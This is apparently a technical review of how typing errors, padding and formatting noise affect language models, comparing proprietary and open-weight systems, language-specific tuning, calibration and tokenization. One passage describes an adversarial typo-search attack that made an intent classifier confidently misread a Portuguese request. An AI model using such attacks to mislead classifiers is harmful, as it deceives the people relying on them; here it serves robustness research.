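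Most of the padding gap comes from quotation marks, which lowered the open models' scores by 11.2 points on average, compared with 3.7 for spaces and 2.4 for line breaks. Quotation marks at the end of a prompt come just before the model's answer, and they may disrupt the form of the answer more than the model's ability to interpret the question. Software that assembles prompts from several pieces could easily leave some quotation marks behind, though customers rarely put ten of them around a question. Anyone building a service on an open-weight model should test for this and strip out such characters.

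The alterations also change which model looks best. A single alteration reorders the six open models in 63% of cases, though a case counts even if only two neighbours with nearly equal scores swap places. For typos, the rank correlation between the clean and altered orders averages 0.82, roughly what three swaps between neighbours would produce among six models.

Comparisons between proprietary and open-source models are no more stable. Qwen3-32B leads Claude by 2.9 points on clean questions but trails it by 0.4 when the questions contain typos. Putting quotation marks around the prompts moves GPT-5 from fifth place to third, although its score falls slightly.

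### How much weight the comparison can bear

Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial models lose about as much as open ones, and their averages for word-level noise are consistent with this. However, the proprietary average covers only two models, a very small sample, and their results differ. Claude lost 6.5 points, less than every open model, while GPT-5 lost 9.3, more than all but one open model.

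GPT-5's figures also look odd. It scored 74.0% on clean questions and between 73.2% and 74.8% with padding. Under every other alteration it scored 70.4% or less, even when the change was only a persona or some spaces around punctuation, which barely lowered most other models' scores. GPT-5 may have been tested on the clean and padded questions under slightly different conditions from the rest. If its true starting point for the typo comparison was about 70%, typos lowered its score by between 5 and 6 points rather than 9.3, and the commercial models lead by about 3 points on typos instead of nearly tying with the open models.

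The minimal reasoning setting, which makes GPT-5's scores only a lower bound, is a separate reason for caution.

The clean scores are also hard to compare. Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters, surprisingly beats Claude Opus 4.5 on clean questions. But the paper has two sets of scores for the open models, and in the other set Qwen3-32B gets only 54.8%. The most likely reason is a difference in scoring. One method takes the answer option to which an open model gives the highest probability, while another lets a model reason freely and then extracts its final answer. The commercial models have the same clean scores in both sets, and they were told to reply with a letter only. If the open models in the table could reason first and the commercial ones could not, the comparison favours the open models. The conclusion about word-level noise still roughly holds in the lower-scoring set, where the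 open models lose an average of 2.7 points across the six word-level alterations.

Drops in accuracy are also hard to compare when a model's clean score is low. Guessing gets about 25% on a four-option test, so Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 43.5% on clean inputs, can lose only about 18 points before it does no better than guessing. Its 9.4-point drop is about half of that margin, while the same drop in Claude would be less than a fifth of Claude's margin. Relative to its margin over guessing, the smallest Llama clearly has the worst drop of the eight models.

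Each average also rests on only six tests, which differ a lot. When Romanou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the six, the 95% interval for the worst word-level drop ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude, from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5 and from 3.2 to 15.6 for Qwen3-32B. The study found no gap in word-level robustness, but these intervals are too wide to rule out a proprietary advantage or disadvantage of several points.

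A smaller comparison on MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA added three more open models: Mistral-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Gemma 3 4B. On these tests the worst word-level drop averaged 9.2 points for the two commercial models and 6.2 for all nine open ones. Mistral-8B had the smallest word-level drop, at 2.8 points, but the largest padding drop, at 17.7. Weak models may have dropped less on these tests because their scores were already low, but Mistral-8B's mixed results are still a good reason not to treat robustness as a single quality.

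These results all come from multiple-choice questions. Romanou and colleagues also tried two other tasks, but only with two open models. On HumanEval, which tests whether models can write working code, word-level changes lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the models copied the broken words into their programs, which then failed to run. On the GSM8K maths problems, the same changes lowered Qwen's score by 14.9 points and Llama's by 3.2, though the two had lost almost exactly the same amount on the multiple-choice tests. Without results for commercial models on these tasks, we can't tell whether the near-tie between commercial and open models would hold there.

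### Tests of newer models

Tests of typing noise tend to lag behind model releases, and many cover only open or only proprietary models. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested 18 open-weight models and no proprietary ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the newest direct comparison in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, testing OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o alongside four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They altered one character in every tenth word, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next letter. This is much lighter noise than in *Brittlebench*. The table averages results on four tests: GSM8K, HellaSwag, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

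| Model | Clean score | Drop from wrong keys | Drop from swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 12.4 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 14.6 | 15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 11.2 | 12.9 |

Taken alone, these results favour the proprietary models, particularly for swapped letters. Qwen3.5-9B is hard to reconcile with the view that ownership explains little. It is recent and scores within a point of GPT-4o on clean inputs, but its score falls almost three times as much as GPT-4o's when letters are swapped.

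The results differ for a larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B, which Zhu and colleagues ran on two of the four tests. Wrong keys lowered its score by one point on each, while GPT-5.4 lost 4 points on GSM8K and 11 on BoolQ. Swapped letters lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 13 points and GPT-5.4's by 15. If proprietary development made models more robust, GPT-5.4 would be expected to lose fewer points than Llama, especially since Llama is more than a year older. However, each of these models answered only 100 questions per test, so one point is a single question, and a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

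*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared Google's proprietary Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the open-weight Qwen3-235B on Korean text. Each Korean syllable block is made up of letters called jamo, so a typo in one letter can change or break the whole block. These typos hurt both models more than missing spaces did. This shared weakness does not show which model is more robust, but it is what one would expect if the damage comes from how models process text in general.

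Open models also differ from one another in robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 of them on sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean inputs, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many points as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. Both models come from Alibaba, have about 7 billion parameters and are free to download, so neither ownership nor size can explain the difference. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test used 500 requests and a single random set of typos, but a difference this large within one family shows that whether a model is open-weight is a poor guide to its robustness.

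Results on formatting suggest that the large padding gap may not extend to the strongest open models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no special prompt, with an expert persona, or with a required answer format. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored between 97.7% and 97.9% across the three conditions, about as steady as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These changes are milder than padding with ten quotation marks, and models scoring above 97% have little room to vary. But even the small models in the study showed no significant sensitivity to the prompt. One of them had seemed sensitive on a set of 77 questions, but the effect disappeared on the larger set.

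No published noise test appears to cover the leading proprietary models released since GPT-5.4, so the evidence on either side may not describe the systems a buyer would choose between today.

### What a fair test of ownership would need

The proprietary and open models in these studies differ in several ways besides ownership, most obviously in size. The open models in *Brittlebench* have between 4 and 70 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, which are probably much larger. Keeping only the three biggest open models lowers the open average from 8.2 to 7.4 points for word-level noise and from 11.3 to 7.5 for padding, so size probably explains some of the padding gap.

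Release date also favors GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out after all six open models and more than a year after the Llama 3.1 models. Developers change their training text and methods with each generation, and the contrast between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 suggests that one generation can make a large difference.

The reasoning budget, or how much a model works through a problem before answering, can change the result within a single proprietary model. GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points to wrong keys without reasoning and 14.7 with reasoning set to high. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 without reasoning and most of the open models in the same study.

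The remaining confounder is the hidden processing that a company's service may apply to a query, such as correcting its spelling or removing stray spaces. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which tested three models on mistyped legal questions, provides a small clue that OpenAI's API does not always correct typos. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano began several answers with "Likely a typo", although its instructions were to give only the letter of an answer, so the misspellings must have reached the model. This evidence comes from one small model and doesn't show how other services treat their queries.

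Researchers could measure the effect of this processing. Some developers, such as DeepSeek, release a model's weights and also sell access to the model through their own API. A tester could send the same clean and mistyped questions to the API and to a downloaded copy of the same version, with identical instructions and settings. If typos lowered the API's score less than the downloaded copy's, the service around the model would be the likely reason.

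Comparing how companies train their models is harder. It would take pairs of one proprietary and one open-weight model, released within a few months of each other, with similar clean scores and the same reasoning budget. Both would read the same mistyped questions, and the same program would score them:

- Ownership effect = average over pairs of (open model's drop − proprietary model's drop)

A positive value would mean that the proprietary models were more robust. Testers can't match the pairs on size while companies keep model sizes secret, so they would have to use rough substitutes such as price and speed. Google makes both the proprietary Gemini models and the open-weight Gemma models. Comparing the two families would hold some of the company's data and methods constant, though Gemma models are generally smaller.

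Each pair would also need far more questions than most of these studies used. Suppose typos change whether an answer is correct on 10% of questions, independently for each model. Detecting a 2-point difference between the two models' accuracy drops would then take about 4,000 questions, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 400. Claude and GPT-5, both proprietary, differ by 5 points on typos alone, so a few pairs would not be enough to say anything about proprietary models as a class.

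## The argument that language-specific tuning trades noise robustness against rejection

Language-specific tuning means training an existing model further on text or instructions in one language. It can bring large gains, as it did for Gemma 3 4B in African languages. According to this argument, a model tuned for one language handles mistyped queries in that language better but answers more of the queries it should decline.

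This is a claim about a matched pair, the tuned model and the model it started from. Both take the same queries in the tuned language:

- Noise gain = base model's drop from typos − tuned model's drop from typos
- Rejection loss = base model's OOD recall − tuned model's OOD recall

The claim holds for a pair if both values are positive. A tuned model that scores five points higher on both clean and mistyped questions has no noise gain. The relevant OOD queries are out-of-scope questions in the tuned language, such as a fluent Vietnamese question about antibiotics put to a Vietnamese shop's AI assistant.

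Tuning a model usually requires access to its weights, so most language-tuned models start from open-weight ones. If the trade-off is real, an open model tuned for Vietnamese might handle typos better than a proprietary system but do worse on rejection, and a reader could easily attribute both differences to ownership rather than tuning.

No published study seems to measure both noise robustness and rejection on a matched pair of models. The claim is therefore a hypothesis, and the closest studies each cover only part of it.

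### The closest tests

Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?*, tested four decision models, which choose from a list of labels instead of writing text. They used Jev through its developer's API. The other three (Quyet, Laya and GLiNER) are open-weight models with about 300 million parameters each. One test added typos that changed about 5% of characters, including slips in Telex, a method of typing Vietnamese accents with ordinary letters. Another removed all the accents, which people often leave out online.

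The table gives macro-F1 scores for the 12 tasks that all four models attempted. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, with all labels weighted equally. Drops are in points.

| Model | Clean score | Drop from typos | Relative drop from typos | Drop from missing accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (API) | 69.4 | 3.1 | 4.4% | 9.5 |
| Quyet (open-weight) | 54.1 | 4.5 | 8.4% | 15.5 |
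| Laya (open-weight) | 44.6 | 2.9 | 6.4% | 13.8 |
| GLiNER (open-weight) | 31.3 | 3.9 | 12.6% | 14.8 |

Laya lost slightly fewer points to typos than Jev, but Jev had the smallest relative loss and was much more robust to missing accents. These results don't test the trade-off, because the study doesn't compare any model with an untuned version of itself, and every query had a correct label on the list, so no query should have been rejected.

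A direct test could mistake a change in a model's bias for a change in its robustness. When the models had to say whether customers' comments were complaints, typos *raised* Laya's score by 9.6 points. Laya had labelled 480 of the 549 clean comments as non-complaints, although only 270 were. With typos it gave that label to 291, so the typos happened to offset its bias towards non-complaints. Similarly, a model that becomes readier to answer will wrongly reject fewer mistyped queries, and so could look more robust even if it understands them no better than before.

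Tuning on clean text may also do little to prepare a model for noise. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares Jev with a version of Laya fine-tuned on clean labelled requests. On clean text, the tuned Laya was more accurate than Jev by 2.3 points in Portuguese and 1.2 in English. With noise such as typing errors, its lead was at most 0.5 points, and under the heaviest mixed noise in English, Jev was ahead by 2.7.

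The tuned Laya therefore lost more accuracy to noise than Jev did. But they are different models, so the comparison doesn't show whether tuning made Laya more or less robust. Laya was also tuned more for a task than for a language.

### A threshold model of the trade-off

A simple invented model shows how the trade-off could arise. Suppose a system gives every query a familiarity score, answers if the score is above 1 and rejects the query otherwise. The scores for each kind of query follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Clean queries have a mean of 2, mistyped queries a mean of 1, and OOD queries a mean of 0. Then:

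- Share rejected = Φ((threshold − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its mean. The mean for mistyped queries is at the threshold, so the system wrongly rejects half of them. The mean for OOD queries is one standard deviation below the threshold, so the system rejects 84% of them.

| | Clean queries rejected | Mistyped queries rejected | OOD queries rejected |
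|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Tuning raises the mistyped and OOD means by 1 | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| Tuning raises only the mistyped mean by 1 | 16% | 16% | 84% |

Language-specific tuning trades noise robustness against rejection if it makes both mistyped and out-of-distribution (OOD) queries more familiar to the system, which then rejects far fewer mistyped queries but answers half of the OOD ones. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because tuning that makes only the mistyped queries more familiar improves noise robustness without weakening rejection.

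Which of these happens probably depends on the training text. General Vietnamese text should make all Vietnamese more familiar to the model, including the antibiotic question. Misspelled versions of requests that the shop supports should mostly make the misspellings more familiar. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tried something similar with models that identify events described in Bangla text. Training on a mixture of clean text and error-filled speech transcripts made the models more robust to noise than training on clean text alone. The study did not test rejection, so its result is consistent with tuning that improves robustness without weakening rejection, but does not confirm it.

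The trade-off can still be worth making. Suppose a service receives 1,000 queries, of which 800 are clean, 150 mistyped and 50 OOD. In the trade-off case, tuning reduces the number of wrongly rejected mistyped queries from 75 to 24 but raises the number of OOD queries answered from 8 to 25. The service then answers 51 more mistyped queries and 17 more OOD queries that it should have rejected. Tuning is worthwhile if an unsupported answer does less than three times the harm of a wrongful rejection, which is the case for a shop recommending socks but probably not for one recommending antibiotics.

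An operator may also undo the damage by moving the threshold. If tuning raised all three means by 1, a threshold of 2 would restore the original rates exactly. If the clean mean stayed at 2 while the other two rose, the same threshold would again reject 84% of OOD queries, but also half of the clean ones. *XDecideBench* (2026), which compares decision models across languages, advises users to fit their confidence policy on data in the language they will serve. Under the model above, they would also need to refit it after every round of tuning.

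The AUROC could fail to show the trade-off at all. Calculated on mistyped and OOD queries, it is 0.76 before tuning and still 0.76 after both means rise together, because the gap between them hasn't changed. If only the mistyped mean rises, the AUROC increases to 0.92. A direct test should therefore report both the AUROC and the rejection rates at the threshold the system uses.

### How realistic the model is

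Language models do contain something like a familiarity score. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Typos pushed this activity away from the patterns typical of the training data, and the autoencoder then reconstructed it less accurately and found more features, most of them apparently spurious. A score combining the reconstruction error and the number of features rose with the number of typos. In the same study, fine-tuning GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, with this information made it more robust.

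Such a score measures how unusual the input is for the model, not whether a service supports the request. Making a language more familiar to the model could therefore plausibly help it handle typos but make it worse at rejecting unsupported requests. This doesn't show that a chat model's own refusals depend on such a score.

The threshold model also counts every answered query as a success, but real systems can give wrong answers with high confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* used an attack that searched for damaging typos to change the Portuguese request "eliminar uma lista" (delete a list) to "eiminar uma lisha". Laya then gave 90% confidence to the intent of turning up the lights, so a higher familiarity score would not have helped the user.

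Comparisons between different models also suggest that a model can both tolerate noise and reject out-of-scope queries well. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude rejected 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries in CLINC150. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model fine-tuned for the task, rejected 58.1%, and a classifier based on word counts rejected 36.4%. When speech recognition had garbled the requests, Claude got 92.5% right in the noisiest condition, compared with 80.0% for the word-count classifier. These models differ in almost every way, so the comparison can't predict how tuning would affect any one of them, but it does count against the idea that a system must accept everything in order to tolerate errors.

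### Two other routes to weaker rejection

The examples used in tuning could also weaken rejection, even without any change in familiarity. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good replies. Suppose a team translates 50,000 such pairs into Vietnamese and, to save money, chooses only pairs with a useful answer. The model then sees 50,000 Vietnamese requests answered and none declined, so it may learn to answer everything.

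Some evidence from outside language tuning suggests that the choice of training examples matters. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three models, each fine-tuned on a different dataset to call functions, which means picking a software tool and filling in its inputs. In 240 of the test cases, the available tool was irrelevant and the model should have called nothing. The three models wrongly called it 17, 11 and 6 times. One of them, asked to find out about traffic laws in Texas, called a tool that searches for lawsuits. The numbers are small, but the gap between 17 and 6 is probably more than chance. The model trained on the dataset designed for greater diversity made the most errors.

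Language-specific tuning can also weaken rejection by erasing earlier training. Developers often teach a chat model to decline some requests before they release it. Further training changes the same weights, so the model can lose this behaviour if the new examples never call for a refusal. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It doesn't apply to tuning a raw base model, which hasn't yet learned to abstain.

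If familiarity is the cause, the tuned model should answer more unsupported queries in Vietnamese but about as many as before in English. If the model has forgotten how to abstain, its refusals should fall in English too, and mixing some of the original refusal examples into the Vietnamese data should prevent the loss. One-sided examples could produce either pattern, depending on how far the model generalises from them, but they should make even a base model answer more readily.

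None of the evidence shows that language tuning destroys a model's ability to abstain, and two results suggest that it does not. In *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026), a fine-tuned model still made no tool calls on requests that needed none, although its starting model rarely produced a valid call and so had little chance to make an unneeded one. *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026) describes an open-weight model for Assamese, a language of north-east India. In its developers' own test of answering from supplied documents, the model refused every adversarial prompt that it should have refused, while the general-purpose models refused none.

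The Assamese result is weak evidence because the test was tiny. Two replies in an unexpected script lowered the model's score on another measure in the same evaluation by 20 points, which implies about ten queries in total, and only some of them called for a refusal. The general-purpose models also made errors other than answering too readily. One of them, a Qwen model, often reported that information was missing from documents that plainly contained it. Still, the result is the opposite of what the claim predicts, and it suggests that a team can both tune a model for a language and train it to refuse.

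### Confidence after instruction tuning in up to 42 languages

The best evidence for part of the argument concerns confidence. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three open-weight base models on general instruction datasets in widely used languages. They then tested the models on two translated versions of MMLU. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages and offers four options per question, while MMLU-ProX covers 29 and offers up to ten. Each language has the same 12,000 to 14,000 questions.

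They calculated how probable each model found every option and scaled these values to add up to 1. A model's confidence is the probability of the option it chooses. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers sort its answers into groups by confidence:

- Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between the group's accuracy and its average confidence)

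The table shows GlobalMMLU results averaged over languages, with calibration errors in percentage points. The last column gives the error when Huang and colleagues tuned with label smoothing, a change to the training targets.

| Model and tuning data | Accuracy before → after | Calibration error before → after | Error with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 32.6% → 37.2% | 5.1 → 31.7 | 4.4 |
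| Gemma 2 2B, Tulu 3 | 32.6% → 35.9% | 5.1 → 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | 35.4% → 37.2% | 4.1 → 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | 35.4% → 39.1% | 4.1 → 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 43.1% → 43.9% | 2.3 → 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 43.1% → 44.0% | 2.3 → 7.3 | 3.8 |

Tuning made calibration worse in all six cases, because confidence rose more than accuracy. The most extreme case was Gemma tuned on OpenHermes, which was right 37% of the time and, if all its calibration error was overconfidence, about 69% confident on average. Calibration also worsened in languages absent from the tuning data, including Yorùbá, where confidence rose but accuracy did not.

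The pattern is less consistent on MMLU-ProX. Accuracy rose by 3.7 to 11.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' summary that gains were marginal or non-existent. Mistral's calibration error also fell slightly, from 15.0 to about 13. The claim that instruction tuning makes models overconfident in every language therefore describes GlobalMMLU well but is too strong as a general statement.

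Huang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on earlier theoretical work that links a model's accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data to the diversity of its internal features. Fine-tuning can reduce this diversity, so the model represents different inputs more similarly. If this also applied to out-of-scope queries, their scores would move closer to those of supported queries, and no threshold could fully separate the two.

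A system that answers whenever its confidence passes a fixed level would answer more queries after tuning, and many of the extra answers would be wrong.

The study provides much less evidence about OOD queries, because every question had a correct answer among its options and the models could not decline to answer. Huang and colleagues call their test data out-of-distribution because the questions differ from the tuning examples, but a good model should still answer them. Confidence might rise just as much on unanswerable questions, or hardly at all. The questions contained no added typos, and the tuning was general instruction tuning, so the study doesn't show how tuning a model for Yorùbá would affect its handling of the language.

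Label smoothing may not fix rejection either. It trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty. With four options and a smoothing rate of 0.1, for example, the target for the right answer is 92.5% instead of 100%, and each wrong answer gets 2.5%. Smoothing removed most of the added calibration error on GlobalMMLU and never lowered average accuracy by more than 0.2 points on either test. But rejection depends on the difference in confidence between supported and unsupported queries, and smoothing could lower confidence equally on both. Huang and colleagues' set-up could be adapted to test this by removing the correct option from some questions, adding "none of these" to every question, and comparing each model before and after tuning.

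## How typing errors cause wrong answers, and what reduces the damage

Before a language model processes a query, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives the model a number for each one. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 uses a tokenizing method called byte-pair encoding, and many later models use a version of it. The method builds its vocabulary from a large sample of text. It starts with single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece, and repeats this 50,000 times. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order.

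"Return" is so common that GPT-2's tokenizer joins its letters into a single token when the word appears in the middle of a sentence. If a customer types "retrun" instead, the tokenizer stops at "ret" and "run" because it has no rule for joining those two pieces. The model receives two familiar tokens, neither of which has much to do with returning a purchase.

The model can use the rest of the sentence to compensate for the typo. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and its layers update that list using the tokens around it, so it can combine "ret" and "run" with "shoes" and "bought". If its training text included enough similar typos, the combination will have much the same effect as the correct word.

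"Retrun" is also one slip away from "rerun", with an extra t from the key beside r. Spelling correctors have long handled such cases by weighing the context together with the slip:

- Odds of "return" over "rerun" = odds from the surrounding words × odds from the slip

Suppose people swap letters twice as often as they press an extra key. Then "retrun" is twice as likely to be "return" with two letters swapped as "rerun" with an extra "t", before considering the context. In "Can I retrun the shoes?", the context might favour "return" by 500 to 1, making the overall odds 1,000 to 1. In "Can I retrun the blood test?", the context might favour "rerun" by 50 to 1, making the overall odds 25 to 1 for "rerun". A language model needs the same knowledge of which words fit a sentence and which slips people make, though it doesn't calculate these odds explicitly.

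A misreading early in a problem can make every later step wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Poppy, who places a quarter of a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle before her mother places a third of the remaining pieces, leaving 500. When the question contained typos such as "piecrs", OLMo 2 7B, an open-weight model, answered 767, 562 and 563 in the three languages they show. The model probably reached the last two answers by taking a quarter of the remaining pieces instead of a third, which would leave 562.5.

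### Typos that make another word, number or name

If a customer hits w instead of e, "Can I return the shoes?" becomes "Can I return the shows?" "Shows" is an ordinary word, so its tokens don't suggest a mistake. The model has to infer "shoes" from the context, which must outweigh the fact that people usually type the word they mean.

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, show several such errors in requests to play an album. In German, "hören" (to hear) became "hörten" (heard), and in French, "veux" (the form of "want" that goes with "I") became "veut" (the form for "he" or "she"). Models misclassified these requests. A human reader would still see from the context that the person wants to hear an album, but the models failed to use it.

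Context often doesn't help a model correct a mistyped number or name. If a customer asks about order 4471 instead of 4417, both numbers are equally plausible. "Tim" and "Tom" differ by one neighbouring key, and either could be the intended payee. Strictly, these errors are not typographical noise, because the intended text can't be recovered. A service can only check the number against the customer's account or confirm the name with the customer before it acts.

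A typo in a name can also stop a model from recognising it as a name. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested this with simulated keyboard slips, because Wikipedia's edit history, their source of real typos, contains few misspelled names. Their published averages imply that BLOOM, with 7 billion parameters, lost about 8 or 9 points and the largest version of Google's mT5 about 2. The researchers suggest that BLOOM's design contributes to its loss, because it processes text from left to right and so labels each word before processing the words that follow. Falcon has the same limitation but lost only about 5 points, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

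### How MulTypo makes its errors

The most detailed results on ordinary typos come from MulTypo, a typo-generating program that Zhao and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. At a typo rate of 10%, the program adds three typos to a 30-word question. It chooses words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word.

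The program never changes the first letter of a word. The weights for the other letters rise evenly from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last, so in "return" the second letter has a 13% chance of being chosen and the last has 27%. The program then picks a wrong key, a missing letter or a swap, each with a probability of 28.25%, or an extra letter, with a probability of 15.25%. A wrong key is always the one immediately to the left or right, since sideways slips are more common. After each typo, the program halves that word's chance of getting another.

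Zhao and colleagues checked the results by asking at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences, half from MulTypo and half from the cruder program described earlier. People found MulTypo's errors significantly more natural in English and in 10 of the other 11 languages. The exception was Arabic, where they accepted an average of 6.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences and 6.6 of the cruder program's.

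Typos can be more natural than random errors and still look unnatural, though. Tamil judges accepted an average of only 6.1 of MulTypo's 15 sentences. Some judges also had limited knowledge of the language they were rating, and only 3 of the 15 Bengali judges were native speakers. Ratings fell as the number of typos rose, which is a reason to give the results at a 10% typo rate more weight than those at 40% or 70%.

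### Results by task

Zhao and colleagues tested nine pairs of open-weight models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The models came from Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 families, and had 1 to 13 billion parameters. Gemma and Qwen were trained on text in many languages, while OLMo was trained mostly on English.

The five tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), answering questions about a passage (Belebele), multiple-choice exam questions (MMMLU), maths word problems (MGSM) and translation (FLORES-200). Typos appeared in the questions and the three worked examples before them, but not in the instructions.

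The table shows scores for the tuned Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, French, German and Hindi.

| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | Points lost from 10% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 12.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 14.7 |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 12.2 |
| Maths problems | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 15.0 |
| Translation | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 5.7 |

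Zhao and colleagues conclude that sentence inference is the most robust task and that reasoning tasks such as maths are the most fragile. Their averages over several models support this. With 10% typos, Qwen's inference score barely changed, while its reading comprehension score fell from just over 50 to about 45. With 70% typos, its maths score fell from about 40 to 27. Typos probably harm maths more than inference because a model can often judge the relation between two sentences from their gist, but one misread detail can ruin a calculation.

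However, the contrast is weaker than it looks because guessing scores about 33% on sentence inference, which has three possible answers. From the lightest to the heaviest noise, Gemma 3 4B lost more than half of its margin over guessing on that task, and it lost 28% of its score on maths, where guessing almost never works.

Harder maths problems gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models in five languages on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American school competition. Accuracy generally fell as typos increased, with the largest losses in Bengali and Russian. Each problem accounts for 1.7 percentage points of a language's accuracy score, so 60 problems are enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not to measure its size.

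With 10% typos, Gemma's largest model had a much smaller relative drop than its smallest (3.7% against 9.9%) but almost the same absolute drop. OLMo shows the same pattern, with a relative drop of 9.5% for its smallest model and 4.3% for its largest, although both lose about 1.7 points.

### Results by language

The next table shows the relative drop in score for each language with 10% typos, averaged over the available tasks. A negative number means the score rose.

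| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Averaged over the three families, the drop is about 2% in English, 4% in German, French and Greek, 7% in Arabic, 9% in Hindi and 11% in Russian and Bengali. Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of training text and to familiarity with the Latin alphabet. Both probably matter, but neither explains every result, since the drop is small in Greek despite its different alphabet and large in Russian despite the plentiful Russian text online.

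Some of these differences may come from the choice of tasks, which varied by language. The Greek average, for example, doesn't include maths or exam questions. Chance also affects the scores. Typos are unlikely to have made Gemma better at English, so a difference of two points in this table means little. Qwen lost less in French, German and Russian than in English.

The models handled typos better when translating from English than when translating into it. The typos are always in the source sentence, so a model translating from Armenian into English has to interpret mistyped Armenian, and it has probably seen much less of that than mistyped English.

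### Why instruction tuning doesn't make models more robust

Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than their base versions but often lost at least as many points when typos were added. On maths problems, scores for Gemma's tuned models fell from about 48 to 33 at a 40% typo rate.

Instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to follow the request, set out its steps and give the answer in the expected form, which raises scores on clean questions. But the training prompts are mostly clean too, so the model gets little practice at connecting "ret" and "run" with "return". The base and tuned versions both get most of that ability from the much larger body of text used to train the base model.

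Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning may even make models more brittle, but they base this on absolute drops in score. Gemma's 15-point drop, from 48 to 33, is a loss of 31%. A base model that scored 30 and lost the same share would drop only 9 points.

### Real typos from Wikipedia

Simulated typos are useful only if they affect models in roughly the same way as real ones. To collect real typos, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues went through edits to 320,000 Wikipedia pages and kept pairs of words that differed by one character. This gave them 9,370 pairs in English and 3,300 to 15,000 in each of five other languages. They fine-tuned nine models of 0.2 to 13 billion parameters and tested them on clean text and on text containing the typos.

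Average losses across all tasks were modest, at 2.3 to 4.3 points. Scores fell by 4.4 to 6.5 points on sentence inference, but by less than one point on sorting requests into seven intents. The inference questions were longer and contained about three times as many typos. A single intact word such as "album" may also be enough to identify the right intent when there are only seven.

Model size made little difference within the mT5 family. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, lost the least (2.27 points), and the smallest, with 0.3 billion, lost the second least (2.47). Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues describe the smallest as the most vulnerable, but this is inconsistent with their own averages.

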